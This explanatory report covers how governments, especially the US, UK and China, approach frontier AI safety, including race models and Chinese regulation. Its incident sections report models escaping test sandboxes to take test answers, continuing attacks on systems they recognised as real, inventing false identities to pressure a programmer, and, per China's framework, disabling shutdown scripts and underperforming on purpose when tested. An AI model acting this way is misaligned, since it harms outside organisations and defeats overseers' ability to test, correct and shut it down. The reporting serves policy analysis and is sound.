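# How governments approach frontier AI safety, and whether some neglect it

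## What do governments mean by frontier AI safety?

Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. Governments took it up as a subject of its own in November 2023, when the countries attending Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park issued a joint declaration. Since then, some governments have imposed legal duties on developers, while others rely mostly on companies' promises. Governments tend to suspect their rivals of neglecting safety to get ahead.

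Few countries have developers of this kind. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, and China produces the best downloadable models. Most other governments are deciding how to deal with systems built abroad.

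### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one in July 2026. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months without changing.

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of a model by people. The standard example is a novice who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Safeguards are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing or helping with harm. OpenAI, for instance, runs classifiers (programs that detect and block high-risk hacking activity) on the models it offers to customers, and switches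 them off for some internal tests.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that run such tests and advise ministers. In July 2026 two of them, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a good score is weak evidence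 that a model could break into a well-run company.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means Moonshot has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download, run and alter them. A filter on Moonshot's own service doesn't affect downloaded copies, and Moonshot cannot recall them. People disagree about whether this makes publishing weights careless, because it also gives small firms and defenders cheap access to good models.

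Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A small, brief case occurred at UK AISI in late July 2026, when staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. In ten of the runs, a model took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, a model invented false identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do. Staff could still shut the models down, but nobody was directing them for up to three days. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, and the institute found no resulting harm outside.

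### Other things that governments call safety

Officials also use "AI safety" to refer to concerns other than frontier risks. The term can mean content control, which keeps models from producing material that the state forbids, child protection, such as preventing chatbots from encouraging teenagers to self-harm, or privacy in the handling of personal data. The Bletchley Declaration lists frontier risks including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and treats human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covers only frontier risks, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright.

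Only some cybersecurity work is part of frontier AI safety. Testing whether a new model could break into a bank is part of it, but a rule requiring the bank to repair its servers is ordinary cybersecurity, and governments had such rules long before frontier models existed.

A government's strictness in one area is very weak evidence of its strictness in another. For example, a government can fine a company heavily over children's data without ever asking whether the company's model would help someone design a pathogen.

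### The Chinese word anquan

Language complicates comparisons with China because the Mandarin word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety and national security. A Chinese document about *rengong zhineng anquan* ("AI *anquan*") may concern models escaping human control, data theft, political speech, or all three, but a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

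In December 2024 the main Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan, a term that the English version gave as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers broadly agree on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, disputes this. Its researcher Alex Colville points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a few months later, also in the name of anquan. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge helped write the standards.

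Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend cultural exchange programmes for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. Two replied with stock statements about government policy and named no programme.

This is good evidence that political control ranks high in what Chinese regulators call anquan. But a question about Uyghur culture can't show whether the same companies also test their models for help with weapons. Readers who count every Chinese anquan rule as frontier safety will overrate China's effort, while those who take anquan to mean censorship will overlook the rules that address severe harm. The only way to avoid both mistakes is to check which harm the regulator is trying to prevent with each rule.

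### What a state can do, and how to judge it

A government that wants safer frontier models has roughly six instruments:

- Binding rules put legal duties on developers, for example to test for dangerous capabilities or to report serious incidents.
- Approval before release makes a launch depend on a regulator. China's filing system for public chatbots works this way, with content among the main things that the regulator checks.
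- Voluntary commitments are promises by companies. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, policies that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable.
- Standards spell out how to do a job such as testing, and they bind a company only where a law or contract refers to them.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for it afterwards. It gives developers a reason for care without telling them what to do.
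- Public testing means that a safety institute examines the model itself, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. In practice, the line between voluntary and mandatory is blurry, because a company that depends on a government's goodwill may not feel free to decline a request. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, describes the American review of models before release as strident, if only nominally voluntary.

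This report assesses each state on four tests, which are what it says, what it requires, what it funds and what it enforces. Speeches and declarations are the easiest evidence to produce, though they do show what a government is willing to be held to. Requirements count for more if they apply to frontier developers and concern severe harm. Funding shows whether anyone has the staff and computing power to check. Enforcement is the hardest to fake, and a law that no regulator has ever applied may change very little. Accusations of neglect often compare a rival's weakest record on one test with the accuser's best record on another, which does not establish that the rival neglects safety.

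### Claude Mythos Preview

Two sets of events in 2026 moved frontier safety from a specialist topic to one for heads of government. In April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. The company called it "strikingly capable" at hacking and gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations (Fortune, 2026). Through an accompanying programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use the model to secure their own software.

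SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using the model without authorization since the day of the announcement, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating.

A private company had judged its own product too dangerous to sell openly and had chosen who would receive it, and calls for regulation followed. In early May the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to evaluate their strongest models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website, which Fortune described as another mixed signal from the administration.

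### The incidents of July to September

The other events were cases in which models under test acted outside their test environments. They came to light between July and September, though some had happened as early as April. Testers usually confine a model to a sandbox, a closed system with no connection to outside computers. In these cases, either the model got out of the sandbox or the sandbox had been connected to outside computers from the start.

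On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, with safeguards reduced. The models escaped the sandbox, entered Hugging Face's production database and took the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and shut down the research model. There had been earlier warning signs, as agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in OpenAI's internal systems in early July, according to the technical report the company published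 in August.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake by the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore regards the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That explains part of what happened, but in four of the six runs the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, noted in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on with the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached that conclusion.

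Meta had a similar case in early August. On 6 August, Frontier Security, an American security firm, reported that Kimi K3 had reached the open internet during a test and copied the answers from a public website, though it attacked nobody. Moonshot made no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Frontier Security argued that the case was worse than it looked because the American models were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for the tests, whereas Kimi K3 behaved this way in the form that anyone can download, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported.

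The point about safeguards agrees with what the British and American institutes found in July. They also found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, which limits the danger for now. Frontier Security ran the test itself, using software that UK AISI publishes, so some news reports were misleading when they said the model had escaped a British government sandbox. UK AISI called the firm's account of that software inaccurate and irresponsible and blamed the firm's configuration, while the firm replied that it had used the default settings, according to the Chinese technology writer 衡宇 (2026), in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*.

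Google was the last to disclose such an incident, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests by Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, that no damage resulted, and that the behaviour was not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions. Google had known since the end of July but felt it did not need to disclose the matter publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that during those weeks Google had been one of the few leading developers without an admitted lapse.

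Government leaders called for stricter screening of models and more secure test environments. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, urged Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models and to return the debate to safe development. When the American and Chinese presidents met in September, Welch cited the incidents as a reason for two governments with little trust in each other to start building channels for later crises.

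The known incidents do not show which countries are most careless. American companies account for most of them, but they also build most of the strongest models and test them extensively. Anthropic found its cases by looking for them, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A country can therefore appear to have had no incidents because its developers do not review their records or are not required to report what they find.

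## Why would one state's neglect of safety endanger the others?

The accidents of 2026 started inside companies' own tests and ended on other people's computers. That alone gives a government some reason to care how carefully foreign developers work. But most accusations of neglect also rest on a worry about competition, which runs as follows:

1. A severe accident with a frontier model, or severe misuse of one, can harm people in countries that had no part in building it.
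2. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise spend on making its models more capable.
3. A state that lets its developers skip this work therefore gains ground on states that insist on it.
4. Governments and companies fear falling behind, so when a rival gains ground this way, they skip some safety work too.
5. One state's neglect therefore endangers the others twice over, through its own models and through the corners that its rivals cut in response.

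Harm from one state's neglect could plausibly cross borders, but the case that it would be severe still rests on forecasts. The break-in at Hugging Face did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do far worse. He fears that within 6 to 12 months it could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, but it only requires a stronger version of a failure that has already happened.

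Researchers who model AI races disagree about who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the careless developer does, in which case a negligent state would mostly harm itself. That may be roughly right when the harm is a chatbot embarrassing its developer, but it is clearly wrong for an engineered pathogen or malicious code that spreads by itself.

The same paper assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive. That is true of some safety work, such as holding a model back for months of testing. Other safety work has benefits that offset the expense and delay. Better security around a model's weights, for example, also stops a rival from stealing them. Amodei adds that job candidates have often chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies then took an interest in those practices. So a state that neglects safety gains less of an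 advantage than a simple trade-off between safety and speed would suggest.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The probability of disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

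A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader's safety level then depends on what the second team would do in response:

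- If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise. On average that is s(1 − e).
- To overtake, the second team has to make up the leader's lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead. A winner's average payoff equals its safety level, so overtaking is worth just under s − lead.
- The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

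The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = lead / e, or s = 1 if that ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a short verbal argument, and it also follows from the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the second team would overtake, because it could get a payoff of almost 0.3 by doing so and only 0.25 by standing aside. Halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead has the same effect.

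Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because lead / e is the safest outcome the model's assumptions allow. If the second team dropped all precautions, even though winning that way would be worth nothing to it, the leader could win only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower. The chance of disaster would then be at least 80%.

Nobody can measure a country's lead or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is also very simplified, with a single winner and a single decision about safety, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can change course after an accident. The model is most useful for showing whether the danger rises or falls when another factor changes.

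### Staying ahead without making an enemy

A government that fears a careless rival can try to get further ahead of it, or to make losing less frightening for both, but pursuing one of these aims often undermines the other. For example, restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips may widen the lead but also convince the rival that the leader means it harm. In the example, such a measure reduces the danger only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Suppose it raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance of disaster stays at 60% if enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but goes up to 70% if enmity rises to 1.

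Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, but sharing discoveries can also shrink the lead that lets the front-runner take precautions. A full merger avoids this because it removes the competitor. Amodei wants the United States to both reduce enmity and protect its lead, by coordinating with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Whether that works depends on how China's government responds to the controls, which the model can't predict.

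In the model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the runner-up, and the runner-up to an American company is usually another American company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later essay in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Much of the pressure to cut corners may therefore come from inside the United States, where the government could relieve it by holding all its developers to one standard. A Chinese developer could still matter more, despite being further behind, if it or its government minded an American victory much more than a second American company would.

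Adding competitors can also raise the risk. With the highest enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula for public capabilities gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing three levels of secrecy, in which each team knows every team's capability, only its own, or not even its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The maximum capability determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking.

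| Enmity | Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or nearly level with its rival, has a reason to gamble. Openness between rivals is safer than private knowledge in the first row, where enmity is moderate, but more dangerous in the last, where enmity is highest and skill counts for more.

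Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The race in the 2013 paper is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results.

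Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. They discuss the wartime race for the atomic bomb, which American and British scientists joined partly because they feared a German programme that never came close to building one. A state that exaggerates a rival's progress or recklessness can therefore become less careful itself.

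In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. The state that is behind holds back until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. It may not hold back if it is capable and hostility is high. This fits the simpler model, in which high hostility and a small lead are also the dangerous combination. China's developers are capable and only some months behind the American ones, so on this account the danger depends heavily on how hostile the two governments are.

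### Does there have to be a race?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that talk of a race can help create one. A government that constantly hears that a rival is racing may drop its own precautions, which gives the rival real evidence that it must hurry. In the model's terms, such talk raises enmity and makes each side overestimate the other.

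Most of the five-step argument still holds despite the objection, because fear of falling behind does harm whether or not it is justified. But the objection does matter for policy, because a false accusation of neglect does harm too, so governments should want good evidence before making one. Something similar may happen between companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, induces others to pursue it too, even as it encourages them to imitate its safety practices.

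In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief that leads states to race is also a reason not to. They argue that a state races because it believes superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, its rivals have strong reason to stop it, possibly by war. They add that haste makes loss of control more likely, and that victory would concentrate so much power that it could undermine the winner's own democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes, on grounds of national self-interest, the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues go further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

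States do have selfish reasons to avoid accidents, since any government wants its own power grid and armed forces to stay under control. But the 2013 model already includes that motive, because a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and the teams in the example still accept a 60% chance of one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that if coming second is bad enough, players race as though the risk were absent, however large the catastrophe.

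The disagreement is largely about how bad it would be to come second. A government has good reason to be careful if it expects to live tolerably under a rival's lead, but if it thinks defeat would mean permanent subjection, it may decide that a disaster would be hardly worse. There is little evidence for either belief, because nobody has yet won such a race.

### Can anyone slow down?

Two of the leading developers slowed down in 2026, although people who think a race is inevitable often say that no developer can risk doing so.

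OpenAI acted first, pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework as reasons for caution. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

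Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as its second halt in three months. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the halt to a model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

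Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Anthropic will wait longer if the model's safeguards are not ready by January, and it is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety projects, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

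Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human guidance.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Constantin also lists earlier calls, including one in July by 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other companies.

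So some companies can slow down. But the pauses fit the race model, which predicts that a leader with some time to spare will spend part of it on safety. Anthropic's six-week pause is a modest share of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models, though a larger share of its lead over American rivals. A long pause, or a pause by a company that was behind, would be a better test of the race model.

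Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a developer gives up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which might eventually let them answer such questions.

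The companies plan to carry on, and their leaders justify this with the race argument. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the logic with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company builds the technology quickly, and 60% when a competitor does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning holds only if the company's confidence in itself is justified, and every competitor can make the same calculation in its own favour.

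Critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Six successive models would add up to only twelve weeks of waiting. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposal doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty for breaking the rules.

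A rival may also refuse to slow down when another state does. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably can't do it alone. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China kept racing, Lifland thinks the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

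President Trump takes the opposite view. In September, days after agreeing with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to Condon, his stated reason was that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". In the 2013 model, a large lead allows a country to take more care.

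## What does China require, and what does it only recommend?

China regulated generative AI earlier than most countries, and a company there can't release a chatbot to the public without the state's consent. The binding rules mostly concern what chatbots tell people. China's plans for loss of control and biological weapons are in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

### What a company must do before a launch

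The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued it together with six other state bodies. Its approval procedure applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots. A company goes through roughly four steps:

1. It checks its training data, tests the model's answers and writes a security assessment.
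2. It submits the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, where officials can test the model themselves before they pass the file to the national CAC.
3. If the CAC accepts the filing, the service gets a filing number, which the company has to display to users.
4. The company also enters its algorithm in a separate national register, with a description and a self-assessment.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register the app with the provincial office. The CAC counted 302 accepted services at the end of 2024.

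The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. This exemption leaves a large gap for frontier safety, because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and some involved unreleased models. A Chinese company running such a test on an unreleased model would have no duties under the Interim Measures, though it would still be liable for a break-in under ordinary law.

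### What the tests cover

The test standard comes from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. TC260 first published the requirements as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 31 risks in the 2024 document fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
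|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation or health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | Wrong medical information |

To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The harmless set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question. There are also rules for training data, which China Media Project describes as instructions for making a "clean" dataset, without politically sensitive content.

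About a quarter of the 31 risks come under socialist values, but the test is only partly political, since some of those risks, such as incitement to terrorism, are crimes in democracies too. None of the 31 covers weapons of mass destruction, a model's hacking ability or loss of control. In the 2024 document, TC260 gave general advice on such dangers but set no test or pass mark for them. It told companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware and biological or chemical weapons.

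Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noticed the same gap in the final national standards, which address current harms rather than emerging frontier risks (*AI Safety in China #21*). A model could therefore meet the standards without anyone having checked whether it would help a novice make a pathogen.

### Labels, fines and enforcement

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both with a label that people can see or hear and with a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label. Labeling may help against fraud and fake news, but it does very little for frontier safety.

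A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a new clause on AI. The clause directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no new duties. The revision's higher fines probably matter more to companies. The maximum rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. The Interim Measures refer to this law for penalties, so the higher fines can apply to chatbot providers.

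Known enforcement mostly concerns content and data. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, includes a September 2025 case in which police penalised an AI company for processing sensitive personal information without first assessing the effect on privacy. That month the national internet emergency centre also published typical security flaws that outside testers had found in AI products, so some testing does happen after launch.

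Wang Zhiwei, of the data and technology centre at the CAC, China's internet regulator, said in September 2026 that the country urgently needed regular professional testing for three problems: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports the remark, along with a plan to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang's public statement was probably meant to prepare for more testing. It also suggests that approval before launch has been stricter than supervision afterwards.

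### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's guidance on severe risks is mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. It lists risks with suggested countermeasures for each. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The table compares the three versions on the main frontier risks.

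| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Adds "prevent loss of control" as a principle, with emergency shutdown as a countermeasure | Adds reported cases, such as models that refused to shut down |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI could make them easier for non-experts to build | Developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training | Biological risk is still recognised |
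| Open weights | Little discussion | Criminals could train malicious models, and flaws could spread to derived models | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can update every copy |
| Self-improving AI | Self-replication only | A sudden leap in intelligence is possible | Signs of recursive self-improvement have appeared |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a long appendix |

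The wording on loss of control in the first two versions comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Much of the account of version 2.0 comes from Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights, but find its countermeasure unsatisfying because it only advises assessing more carefully how flaws spread.

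The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is that it describes recent events involving loss of control, where earlier versions speculated about the future. In the original Chinese text, a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last description matches OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust, a common worry among Western researchers too.

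In a preface passage on recursive self-improvement, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. The committee also wants research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. These passages are hard to reconcile with a claim that Chinese officials don't know about such risks or refuse to discuss them.

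TC260 criticises open models because they can lose their safeguards, and closed models because their safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. According to a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), 3.0 lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Such rules may deter ordinary firms, but a criminal who has already downloaded the weights has little reason to obey them.

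Officials have been vaguer about biological weapons. On 15 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make them. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework released the day before and to China's general concern for safety, but did not discuss biology, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC had said that AI was lowering the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, but had presented this as a matter of research ethics.

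Wang was presenting the CAC's list of five AI risks, which shows how broadly Chinese officials use the word *anquan*. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that he listed extreme loss of control second and cited recent escapes of frontier models as evidence. The fifth risk was "technological hegemony", by which he meant export controls and false foreign test reports that smear other countries' models. Framework 3.0 likewise counts other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk. Critical foreign tests, even sound ones, will be less likely to persuade a regulator that regards them as an attack.

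### Innovation as the first priority

One sentence in the principles of version 3.0 makes promoting innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务) and preventing and defusing risks the starting point and end goal. This is standard official language, and version 1.0 already contained the same formula. Critics can quote the first phrase as proof that safety comes second, but the full sentence leaves open which aim takes precedence when the two conflict.

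TC260 recommends a tolerant approach to research and use, with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with lighter rules) that leave room for mistakes. It calls for prompt action only against risks to the public's rights and interests, national security or human survival. This amounts to letting companies go ahead unless officials see serious danger, and the American and British governments could describe their own policies in much the same way.

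### Risk grading and the appendix on agents

Version 2.0 introduced a way to grade risks by three factors, which version 3.0 keeps: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A model that a hospital chain uses to recommend drug doses to millions of patients would rank far above the same model drafting letters in a single office, and would call for stronger precautions. The regulators of each industry are supposed to adapt the scheme to their field. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard.

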